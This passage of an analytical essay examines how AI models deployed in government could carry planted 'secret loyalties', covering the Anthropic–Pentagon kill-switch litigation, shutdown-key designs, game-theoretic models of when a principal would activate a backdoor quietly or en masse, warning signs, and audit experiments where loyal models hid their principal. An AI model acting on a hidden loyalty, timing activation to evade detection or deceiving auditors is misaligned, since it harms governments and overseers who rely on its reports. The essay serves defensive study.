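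In a March filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic could try to disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations. Anthropic replied that it could not. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court it had no kill switch for models the Pentagon had deployed, and no way to see how the Pentagon was using them.

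The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it to the department or its main contractor. Unlike ordinary software, Claude can only be updated by training a new model to replace the old one, and the department and the cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

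The government then changed its argument, telling the court that its true concern was a "poisoned" new version, not real-time access. The judge saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would supply one and noted that many other suppliers could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism.

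A month later, the appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that this law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only subversive or deceptive conduct.

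On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

The two sides disagree less on the technical question than their rhetoric suggests. A supplier may be unable to change the model a customer is running today but still be able to plant something in next year's model. The department's tests before deployment offer some protection, but the laboratory results on narrow loyalties suggest that they could miss one.

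If Anthropic can't disable the Pentagon's copies of Claude during a war, it can't disable them during a mass activation either. It might not know that anything was wrong. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring software can't intervene. The Pentagon would by itself have to recognise the attack and stop the copies.

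The appeals court's ruling may discourage suppliers that want defence contracts from building an emergency stop. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that under the ruling, the government could treat a supplier as a risk merely because it can cut off access or send out updates. An emergency stop controlled by the supplier would presumably count as well.

### Institutions that depend on the model

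The ban on Anthropic also tested how quickly institutions can stop using a model. Trump announced it on a Friday afternoon. The Office of Personnel Management told its staff it had blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for other agencies. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available inside the Treasury. The defence department gave its offices 180 days to comply.

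The 180 days was a deadline, so it doesn't show how long removal had to take, and a department under attack would move faster than one in a contract dispute. The wide range still makes sense, because an agency can block a website in minutes, but a model that contractors have built into other software is much harder to remove. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and by the following Monday it was telling employees to work out what depended on Claude and what they could use instead. In an emergency, the department would need to know both before disabling the model.

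Dependence on the model also slows the decision to stop it. If a government can't pay pensions, admit hospital patients or pass orders to the police without the model, officials who know this will want to be very sure before they stop it, and the deputy minister can exploit their caution. If the ministries are more afraid of losing the model than of obeying him, he may not need the copies to do anything dramatic.

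A government can reduce this pressure by keeping another supplier's model ready, or by having staff who can still do urgent work by hand. It can also practise switching the model off. A ministry that does this for an hour every few months will learn which services fail, which staff can't be reached and how long the process takes.

### Undoing the damage

Stopping the copies does not reverse what they have done. If they change every minister's password in the first ten minutes, the ministers will still be locked out after the last copy stops. A forged order may already have sent a regiment to the wrong city.

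The faulty CrowdStrike update shows how large the gap can be between stopping a problem and recovering from it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which makes security software, sent a defective file to customers' Windows machines. By the company's account, it released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

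CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. This did little for those that had already crashed, because many could not stay running long enough to receive a repair. Somebody had to start each of these machines in a special mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike said that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 25 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

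All this happened with an honest supplier that knew which file was at fault and wanted to help. The NotPetya malware is closer to what a hostile principal might use. On 27 June 2017, attackers spread it through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The malware made computers unusable and moved through company networks by itself, so M.E.Doc's makers could not have stopped it by withdrawing the update. Andy Greenberg reported in WIRED magazine in 2018 that it brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

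The shipping company Maersk was among the victims outside Ukraine. Its chairman said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Greenberg found that Maersk had lost nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. In a mass activation, a disconnected machine can also hold the only records that the attack didn't reach, but it can be dangerous because nobody can switch it off remotely.

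No committee can respond in 45 seconds, so if the harm is that fast, defenders have to slow it down beforehand by limiting what each copy can do. Suppose the deputy minister needs to lock 20,000 accounts, and the login system lets each copy lock no more than five an hour. His 1,000 copies would need four hours, whereas without the limit they might need only minutes. The officials in the earlier example, who take an hour to contain the hosted copies, would stop them after about 5,000 locks. That would still be serious damage, but the coup may well have failed. The limit has to be in the login system itself, because a compromised model could ignore a limit written into its instructions.

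A developer can shut down centrally hosted AI copies from one place, whereas NotPetya had no off switch. If the developer is honest and can act in time, it can stop 95 per cent of the copies in the example this way.

### Who should hold the off switch

Having that one place is also the main objection to an off switch, because anyone who can stop every copy of a model that a government relies on has power over that government. A foreign service could bribe whoever controls the switch, or the deputy minister could control it himself and use it to paralyse the ministries that oppose him. The defence department made a similar complaint when it accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" over the military, although it was objecting to contract terms, not an actual switch.

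Someone who can only stop the copies has a narrower power than a compromised model's principal, because they can't order the copies to draft a decree or vouch for a false announcement. But if a government can't function without the model, stopping it may be enough.

The best reply is that several people can share the authority. Suppose there are five keyholders. Each has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the plot, and each honest one has an 80 per cent chance of answering in time. If they are independent of one another, the chances depend on how many must agree:

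| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that honest keyholders can stop the copies in time | Chance that plotters can stop the copies by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 97.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 86.2% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 19.3% | 0.001% |

With a single keyholder, the copies would be stopped in time in only 72 per cent of cases, and there would be a 10 per cent chance that the keyholder was in the plot. Letting any two of five keyholders act together improves both figures. Requiring all five to agree makes misuse almost impossible, but it also lets any plotter among them block the shutdown.

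The keyholders' independence is doubtful. If the deputy minister appoints all five, the table is useless. The keys are safer with people who owe their jobs to different institutions, such as the developer, the civil service, parliament and the courts. Even then, they may all be asleep at the same time, or all rely on the same compromised model for information.

Stopping and restarting the model also call for different rules. Two keyholders might be enough to pause it for an hour, while a longer shutdown or an early restart might need four. A wrongful pause would then end by itself, and a plotter couldn't restart the model early to get around a pause. Each ministry could also have the power to stop its own copies without outside approval. That would let an honest ministry protect itself and limit any disruption by a dishonest one to its own offices.

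A rule that two people must approve a command divides authority only if the system rejects commands from one person. xAI already had a review process for changes to Grok's instructions, but somebody got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident, in February.

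## When a principal would act and when they would wait

The deputy minister could stage his coup this year, while the government is fairly popular, or wait for a crisis in which the army might welcome him. Waiting is risky because somebody may discover the model's loyalty first, or the ministries may replace the model. The contractor also has to decide when to act, because each biased document risks exposing a model he might want to use for a much bigger contract next year.

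The political scientist Robert Axelrod described the general problem in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). A government may be able to surprise an enemy with a cracked code, a spy or a new weapon, but using such a resource usually risks revealing it. Axelrod asked when a government should take that risk and when it should save the resource for something more important.

### Double agents held back for Normandy

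Britain faced this choice in the Second World War with German spies it had caught and persuaded to change sides. They kept reporting to Germany, but British intelligence decided what they reported. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don who helped to run them, wrote an official account in 1945, which he published in 1972 as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*. The British gave the Germans harmless information, known as chicken feed, and built up the agents for a moment when they could do something decisive.

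A double agent known as Garbo sent the Germans reports from a large network of invented sub-agents. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the Germans completely trusted this network by 1944. When the Allies landed in Normandy that June, the double agents helped convince the German command that the main invasion would still come at Calais. British intelligence had expected the story to hold for ten days at most, but The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* reports that Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais throughout July and August.

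Waiting worked very well here, and the deception lasted much longer than the people running it expected. But this is a famous success. A spy held back for a major occasion that never comes leaves no such story, so the historical record probably makes waiting look better than it is.

A dormant model is also easier to maintain than a double agent. Garbo had to keep sending reports, and his handlers had to keep hundreds of invented details consistent. The deputy minister doesn't have to invent anything, because his copies earn the ministries' trust by doing their ordinary work.

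### The model

Axelrod returned to the problem with Rumen Iliev in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), which adapts the earlier model to attacks on computers. Their attacker has one resource and decides in each period, such as a year, whether to use it. The model has six quantities:

- s, the stakes, is how much a use would gain in the current period. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the likelihood of various stakes in future.
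- T, the threshold, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker acts.
- G(T) is the average gain from a use, given that the stakes have reached the threshold.
- w, the discount, is the value today of one unit of gain in the next period.
- S, stealth, is the chance that the resource is still usable next period if the attacker uses it now.
- P, persistence, is the chance that the resource is still usable next period if the attacker leaves it alone.

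Let V be the value of holding the resource. If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of keeping a resource worth wV. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing now and has a chance P of keeping it. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV

Moving every term that contains V to the left and dividing gives

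V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

The best threshold maximizes V. A low threshold lets the attacker act often, but a high one saves the resource for occasions that matter. Stealth and persistence both make the resource more valuable. High persistence raises the best threshold because waiting is safer, while high stealth lowers it because the attacker can probably use the resource again.

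### An example with a die

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year and w is 0.9. The dormant loyalty has a 95 per cent chance of lasting another year, so P is 0.95. A mass activation always exposes it, so the deputy minister's S is 0. The loyalty has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the contractor's quiet use, so his S is 0.8.

If the deputy minister waits for at least a 4, he acts in half of all years and gains 5 on average. V is then 2.5 / (0.145 + 0.4275), or 4.37. The same calculation for every threshold gives:

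| Lowest roll at which the principal acts | Value of mass use (S = 0) | Value of quiet use (S = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| 2 | 3.89 | **12.94** |
| 3 | 4.20 | 12.77 |
| 4 | **4.37** | 11.76 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 9.65 |
| 6 | 3.48 | 5.97 |

The deputy minister should wait for a 4, whereas the contractor should act on anything except a 1. Quiet use is worth about three times as much in total as mass use, because the contractor expects to repeat it. At the same stakes, one mass use would therefore have to gain about three times as much as one quiet use for a principal to choose it. Control of a government could easily be worth far more than three times as much as a biased briefing, but only if the coup succeeds.

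The deputy minister loses less than 4 per cent of the value if he waits for a 3 or a 5 instead of a 4. Defenders therefore shouldn't expect to use the model to predict when he will act, even if they knew all his figures.

Changing the stakes has a bigger effect. Axelrod and Iliev argue that in international affairs the biggest events matter far more than typical ones, and they suggest a die that pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With those payoffs, the deputy minister should wait for the fifth face and the contractor for the fourth. If the stakes are the same every year, waiting gains nothing, and the best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible. Their example is criminals with stolen credit card details. A contractor who bids for much the same contract every month is in a similar position.

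A model's good record is less reassuring if its principal is patient. If the deputy minister is waiting for a crisis, three calm years in the ministries are almost no evidence of what his copies will do when it comes. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. In his 1979 paper, Axelrod wrote that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

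### What stealth and persistence might be

The threefold advantage of quiet use depends heavily on the invented value of 0.8 for S. For real software, Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which attacks using previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. If such attacks end at a constant rate, about 31 per cent last a full year. They also cite research in which other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two popular web browsers over three years. If rediscovery is the only way to lose a flaw, that suggests a yearly persistence of at least 0.98.

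With S at 0.31 and P at 0.98, quiet use is worth 5.96 and mass use 4.47. To break even, a mass use would then need to gain only a third more than a quiet one, instead of three times as much.

Neither benchmark fits a compromised model well. The 312-day figure excludes attacks that nobody ever found, so S may be higher than it implies. Persistence may be lower, because a ministry can replace its whole model at once, whereas a new version of a browser may still contain an old flaw.

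A principal also has some control over stealth. The contractor can ask for a slight bias or an obvious one, and the slight one will go undetected for longer but gain him less. *Spies in a barrel* (2025) presents a formal model of counterintelligence in which the state learns from foreign agents' earlier actions and the agents can moderate what they do in response. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, by contrast, the attacker can only use the resource or leave it unused.

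### Four attempts to fit the model to history

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to three cases of computer attack and one of economic pressure. Stuxnet, a computer worm, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. It was also stealthy, damaging the centrifuges in short bursts while the control panel showed normal speeds, and it went undetected for 17 months. In their model, a stealthy resource with low persistence is best used early, and Stuxnet's makers apparently did use it early.

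Shortly after Stuxnet became public, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the poor stealth and quick use to the high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show that it would respond.

Their third case is the Chinese army's long-running espionage against American companies, which China denies. The stakes on an ordinary day were modest, so under the model, saving the resource seems the better choice. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its methods to become obsolete soon or some targets to take years to notice the spying.

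China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010 is the closest of the four cases to a mass activation. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of these materials, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. When Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. China's control of the supply might have lasted for years but could work as leverage only once, and China used it over the detention of one captain. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited.

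These cases illustrate the model well but hardly test it, because low persistence, high stealth and high stakes can each explain early use, and the paper doesn't measure any of them independently. When none of the three fits, as with the rare earths, the paper treats the decision as a mistake. The deputy minister could make the same mistake, so a ministry shouldn't count on him to wait for the best moment.

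### A rival model that includes losses

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin object that Axelrod and Iliev never define stakes properly. They point out that people in a polarised government treat every situation as high stakes. They also argue that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and that Axelrod and Iliev's model does not explicitly include the damage an attacker suffers when somebody discovers the attack.

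Their own model drops the stakes and asks for the best time, τ, to start using the resource:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ_{t>τ} w^t (E[G(t)]S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)](1 − S^(t−τ)))

G(t) is now the gain in period t, and L(t) is the loss in each period after discovery, written as a negative number. E is the expected value. Once the attacker starts, the resource produces gains until somebody discovers it, and losses after that.

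If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, Paulson and Griffin show that the attacker should act either immediately or never. Suppose the contractor gains 5 a year while undetected, has a 50 per cent chance of staying undetected each year, and loses 1 a year after discovery. With a discount factor w of 0.9, acting now is worth about 0.9, so he should start. If he would lose 2 a year after discovery, acting is worth about −7.3, and he should leave the model alone. He has no reason to wait in either case because later years offer no higher stakes. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, waiting is worthwhile only because the stakes vary.

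The formula multiplies the first gain by P^τ, the chance that the resource survives until the attacker uses it, but doesn't apply this factor to later gains and losses. An attacker could therefore still collect from a resource that had already failed. Correcting this doesn't change the rule when gains and losses are constant, because each year of delay then multiplies the same total by wP.

Paulson and Griffin also simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, with gains rising and falling at random. The best time to act was usually the last step when gains changed by 5 at a time, but close to the first step when they changed by 50. Paulson and Griffin conclude that volatile gains favour early use. Their Stuxnet example shows the opposite, as immediate use was always best when gains changed by 1 at a time, but only about 35 per cent of the time when they changed by 5.

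Both results come from picking the best moment in each simulated history after seeing how it turned out. The deputy minister would have to choose the day of his coup without knowing what happens later, so the simulations are poor evidence of what he would do. Paulson and Griffin's treatment of losses is more useful, especially for someone like the contractor, who has a legitimate business to lose.

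### Replacing the model can bring the danger forward

A dormant loyalty is less likely to last if the ministry replaces or audits its models more often. If P falls from 0.95 to 0.8 in the die example, the deputy minister's threshold falls from 4 to 3 and the contractor's from 2 to 1. The contractor might as well act every year, because using the model is now no riskier than leaving it alone.

Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about the market in unknown software flaws. When more people search for flaws, someone else is likely to find any particular one sooner, so its owner has more reason to use it quickly. The extra searching also makes each flaw less valuable to hold.

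The ministry is still somewhat safer, because the chance that the deputy minister ever gets to use his loyalty falls from 95 per cent at the original persistence to 91 per cent with P at 0.8. It would have fallen to 83 per cent if he had kept waiting for a 4, so settling for a 3 undoes most of the ministry's gain. It also raises his chance of acting in the first year from one in two to two in three.

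The die makes good opportunities unrealistically common. If only one year in 20 offers any chance of a coup, the deputy minister can't respond to a lower P by accepting a slightly worse year, so his chance of ever acting falls from 51 to 21 per cent when P falls to 0.8. Frequent replacement therefore protects a government much better against plots that need a rare crisis than against plots that could go ahead in most years.

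Replacement also makes mass use relatively more attractive. A new model removes the loyalty whether or not anybody is using it, so the contractor's S should fall along with P, from 0.8 to about 0.67. The value of quiet use then drops by 31 per cent, but that of mass use drops by only 10 per cent, because a principal who plans to act once loses less future use. To be the better choice, a mass use would need to gain only about 2.3 times as much as a quiet one, down from three.

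Better detection of quiet use has a similar effect. Suppose closer reviews halve the contractor's stealth to 0.4 and leave P at 0.95. Quiet use loses half its value and his threshold rises from 2 to 4, so the ministry ends up with fewer biased documents. But a principal who could do either would now prefer mass use if it gained only about 1.5 times as much as quiet use. A ministry that improves its document reviews should therefore also improve its ability to stop a mass activation at the same time.

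#### Retirement dates

AI developers usually tell customers in advance when they will retire a model, so that customers can test the next one. A single value of P can't describe this, because the model is fairly unlikely to be replaced before the retirement date and is gone afterwards.

In the die example, a deputy minister who knows that his model has three or more years left should wait for a 4. With two years left he should accept a 3, and in the last year he should accept anything. The ministry can therefore expect more risk as a retirement date approaches, particularly if the next model comes from a different supplier. In the most important offices, such as those that control logins, it could reduce this risk by replacing the model before the announced date.

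A developer's retirement date also may not apply to every copy. A ministry that runs the model on its own machines might keep it for years after the developer retires it, and a dormant loyalty would remain in that copy.

#### Loyalty passed to the next model

Replacement removes the loyalty only if the new model doesn't inherit it. Suppose the ministries replace their model every year, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody discovers the loyalty first. If h is the chance that the next model inherits it, persistence is 0.95h, and the deputy minister's best threshold depends on h like this:

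| Chance that the next model inherits the loyalty | Persistence | Lowest roll at which he should act |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 2 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the model every year achieves nothing if each new model is certain to inherit the compromise, but if inheritance is impossible, the principal has to act in the first year or give up. A government that wants to benefit from replacing its model therefore needs some assurance about how the developer trained the new one, because a new version number doesn't show whether the compromise was carried over.

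### Quiet use and mass use draw on the same model

The two columns of the die table treat the deputy minister and the contractor as if each had his own model. If one principal wants to use the same model quietly now and for a coup later, every quiet use endangers the coup. The loyalty has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten years of quiet use at S = 0.8, compared with 60 per cent for ten idle years at P = 0.95.

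He may still do better by combining the two kinds of use. Suppose a mass use gains three times as much as a quiet use at the same stakes. If he must commit to one kind, the mass use is worth 13.1 and the quiet use 12.9. If he can choose each year, his best plan is to wait on a 1, use a few copies quietly on a 2 to 5, and activate all of them on a 6, which is worth 14.1.

In this example, the principal does best by mixing quiet uses with a mass activation when the mass activation gains him between about 2.6 and 5.1 times as much as a quiet use. Below that range, he should never risk a mass activation. Above it, small favours aren't worth the danger to the coup, and the copies should stay dormant until he is ready. A ministry would therefore see no suspicious documents from either an honest model or one whose principal has the most ambitious plans.

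Quiet use may also make a later coup more likely to succeed, for example if biased advice puts the deputy minister's friends in important posts. A year of quiet use lowers the loyalty's chance of surviving from 95 to 80 per cent. Leaving aside any immediate benefit, it is worth doing only if it raises the value of the coup by more than 19 per cent. Ten years of preparation would have to make the coup 5.6 times as valuable. Preparing briefly just before the coup is therefore more plausible than preparing for a decade, unless the preparation is very hard to detect.

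Two principals might also share one planted behaviour. If the contractor discovers the deputy minister's password and uses it out of greed, he could expose the coup. The deputy minister can't control how careful the contractor is, so he has a reason to act sooner. If each knows about the other, the contractor may hurry too.

### Crises, punishments and fear of discovery

In the die example, nobody can influence the roll, but a deputy minister might be able to create a better opportunity, for instance by provoking a strike or a border dispute. Suppose he can arrange a crisis worth 6 next year. Waiting a year keeps 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, of that value, so the crisis is worth 5.13 to him now, and he should turn down even a 5 this year. A principal who can make his own opportunity may therefore look unusually patient until shortly before he acts.

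Punishment can deter him, depending on which acts are punished. Suppose a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success, and failure is worth −10 to him on the die's scale. Even if he rolls a 6, his expected result is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10, or −0.4, so he should never attempt it. The threat deters him only if he expects the authorities to identify him, which is more likely for a man who appoints himself head of government than for a foreign service that only wants to cause damage.

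A penalty for having planted the loyalty may instead make him act sooner. Suppose he would face a penalty of 20 if the loyalty were discovered while the copies were dormant, but a mass activation would put him beyond the reach of the courts. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year, waiting adds an expected penalty of 1 a year, and his threshold falls from 4 to 3. The penalty also lowers the value of the scheme from 4.37 to 3.73, so it might deter him from planting the loyalty. A government could keep this deterrent and reduce the pressure to act by promising leniency to anyone who reveals a loyalty before using it.

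An investigation can create the same pressure within hours. If the deputy minister hears that auditors will test the model on Monday, he may decide that Sunday is his last chance. If the ministry expects him to think that way, it may shut the model down on weak evidence, and if he expects that, he may act on Saturday. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling examined whether this kind of mutual fear could make an attack more likely between two rational opponents. The ministry can reduce the danger by preparing the shutdown before it starts the audit and by telling as few people as possible about the audit.

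## Warning signs and who is placed to see them

Signs of the deputy minister's plot could appear years before anyone orders the audit he may fear most, and different people would see different signs. The developer sees the training data, and the host (whoever runs the machines) sees traffic from many offices at once. A ministry sees its own documents. An outside auditor sees what the others agree to show, and the public sees only the model's answers. Every sign could also have at least one innocent cause, so none of them proves a compromise.

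### Before anyone uses the loyalty

The earliest signs are in the training data, which usually only the developer can see. They might include a batch of conversations that all put one politician's interests first, or files with no record of who added them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging the source of every piece of data and every change to it, and planting known bad samples that the developer's filters ought to catch. If those samples get through, somebody may have weakened the filters. But each of these signs can also have an innocent cause, since filters miss things by accident, engineers forget to keep records, and many articles on the internet praise politicians.

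The next place to look is the weights. A developer can compute a hash of the finished file, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. The host can then compare it with the hash of the file it is running. A mismatch shows only that the files differ. The host may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply, or installed an approved update that nobody logged. Banerjee and Aarne add that checking is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed file to compare them with.

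Once the model is in use, its backdoor may activate by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. Customers and the public are well placed to notice accidental activations because they hold far more conversations with the model than the developer's testers do.

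A principal who wants fewer stray activations may need more poisoned data, which gives the developer more to find. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor to compare with their loyal models. After about 1,000 training examples, it responded to its trigger every time, but it also produced the planted sentence in 21 per cent of tests without the trigger. It took 16,000 examples to bring that down to 1 per cent.

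One stray activation looks like an ordinary mistake, so a single report of one is of almost no use, but ten reports from different offices that all mention the same contractor deserve an investigation.

Unexplained pressure to put one supplier's model everywhere may be a sign of a planned mass activation, which needs wide deployment. Procurement staff and rival suppliers would probably see it first. It is a weak sign, because governments often adopt technology quickly for ordinary reasons. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Using a single supplier can also be cheaper and simpler. The pressure is more suspicious if the official behind it also opposes outside audits and can't say why. Watching for this sign would not help detect the contractor, who needs only three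 offices.

A loyal model could do its principal favours almost anywhere, but if the principal wants the next model to inherit the loyalty, the loyal model has to affect the next one's data, weights, instructions or rewards. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this interference with training as a predictable place to watch. The developer could look for a model that takes an unusual interest in choosing training data, or that resists changes to its own goals. But developers now give their models a lot of the work of choosing training data, so the interest may be part of the job.

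### While a few copies are in use

The contractor's copies do careful, unbiased work except when his interests are at stake. The ministry has the documents, so it is in the best position to notice these exceptions, and losing bidders have the strongest reason to look for them. The developer may not be allowed to read the documents.

The model may favour the contractor for innocent reasons. The contractor may deserve to win, or it may be a famous company that gets a lot of praise in the model's training data, while its smaller rivals are barely mentioned. Swapping the companies' names in old bids can rule out the first explanation but not the second. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests comparing any favouritism with the normal variation in how the model treats different people and organisations.

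When the ministry swaps names, it should try several rivals that have little in common. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without any examples of when not to act, and its loyalty spread to politicians who resembled the principal. It acted for one of them in nine of 17 conversations, and for another in none of 11. If the contractor's copies had a loyalty like this, they might also favour a company very similar to their principal, and the ministry would see no difference when it swapped the two names.

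The other sign of selective use is unusual contact with particular copies. An odd phrase might keep appearing in documents that reach the same three offices, or an outsider might send those offices far more material than he sends to others. The host or the ministry could find this in stored messages. But the phrase might come from a template, and the outsider might be a supplier who routinely sends many documents. A model that needs no instructions would leave no such sign. If investigators do find suspicious messages, they can try testing the model with similar ones.

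### While many copies are in use

During a mass activation, the same departure from normal appears in unrelated places at once. The interior ministry might find that its minister can't log in while the finance ministry finds that its payments have stopped. Each seems to have an ordinary fault, and only somebody who hears from both can see the pattern. A host that runs the model for every ministry could see it first. The public may see it soon afterwards, as users did with Grok.

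A faulty update can look like the activation of compromised models, but it usually begins when the developer releases something, and the harm doesn't benefit anyone in particular. If nobody has released anything, or if faults in six ministries all help the same man, the innocent explanation is harder to believe.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend a centre where US national security agencies and AI developers would share information about threats. A government needs something similar for its own ministries, even if only a phone number they all report to.

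Figures from Anthropic suggest that the two plots would look different to a central monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its own AI agents' work each week, or about 600 an hour. If a ministry's monitor flagged records at the same rate and the deputy minister's 1,000 copies each set off one flag at nine o'clock, the total for that hour would rise to about 1,600. The contractor's 120 biased documents, even if all were flagged, would be among more than ten million flags over two years.

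Few of those flags would reach a person. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the 100,000 each week, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. This is a sensible way to handle the volume, but the AI monitors may themselves be compromised.

| Sign | Use it points to | Who could see it | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data that favours one person, or that nobody recorded adding | Either | Developer | Admiring articles from the internet, poor record-keeping |
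| Weights that differ from the approved file | Either | Developer, host, customers who hold the weights | Compression, an unlogged update |
| Stray activations | Either | Customers, public | Ordinary mistakes |
| A model that interferes with its successor's training | Either | Developer | Work that the developer assigned |
| Unexplained pressure to use one supplier everywhere | Mass | Procurement staff, rival suppliers | Lower prices, convenience |
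| Favouritism only where one party's interests are at stake | Selective | Customer, losing bidders, outside auditor | A better bid, a more famous company |
| Unusual contact with particular copies | Selective | Host, customer | Template wording, an enthusiastic supplier |
| The same departure from normal in unrelated places at once | Mass | Host, developer, public | A faulty update, an outage |

### Audits by conversation

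The simplest way for an auditor to check a model before any signs appear is to question it. Lamerton and Roger tested how well this works on their three loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They used five methods, including asking the model directly whom it served, writing the first words of a confession for it to finish, and letting it write both sides of a conversation.

They also varied what the auditor knew. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the next, the auditor knew that these can include secret loyalties. A third auditor also knew what would activate this particular loyalty, a fourth knew the principal's name instead, and a fifth knew both. Each model gave 150 replies at each level, and these are the shares that revealed the loyalty:

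| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the name nor the condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal's name only | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| The name and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Auditors found something only when they had the name. Even if only 3.3 per cent of replies reveal the loyalty, an auditor can keep asking. If replies were independent, about 90 would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one that revealed it. Testing 25 names would take about 2,250 replies, which would cost very little.

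But a real auditor would have more trouble recognising a revealing reply. Lamerton and Roger checked by hand every reply that an AI judge had flagged, and counted only the 71 of 106 that matched the loyalty they had planted. Models often invent hidden objectives under this kind of questioning, and an auditor who doesn't already know what was planted can't easily tell an invented objective from a real one.

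The same problem affected Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. When Petri was given both the name and the condition, the three loyal models behaved loyally in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, but the original, untampered version of the smallest model produced similar behaviour in 70 per cent. Each model had only 20 conversations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an auditor with no clean model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong one.

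Comparing names also helps. When Lamerton and Roger questioned the 7-billion-weight model with full knowledge, the model showed the loyalty in 18 per cent of replies for the real principal's name and in 4 to 8 per cent for the names of four other politicians. An auditor who doesn't know the condition would have to try many combinations of name and condition. Testing 25 names with 100 conditions, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations. A large developer could probably afford this, but Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad list.

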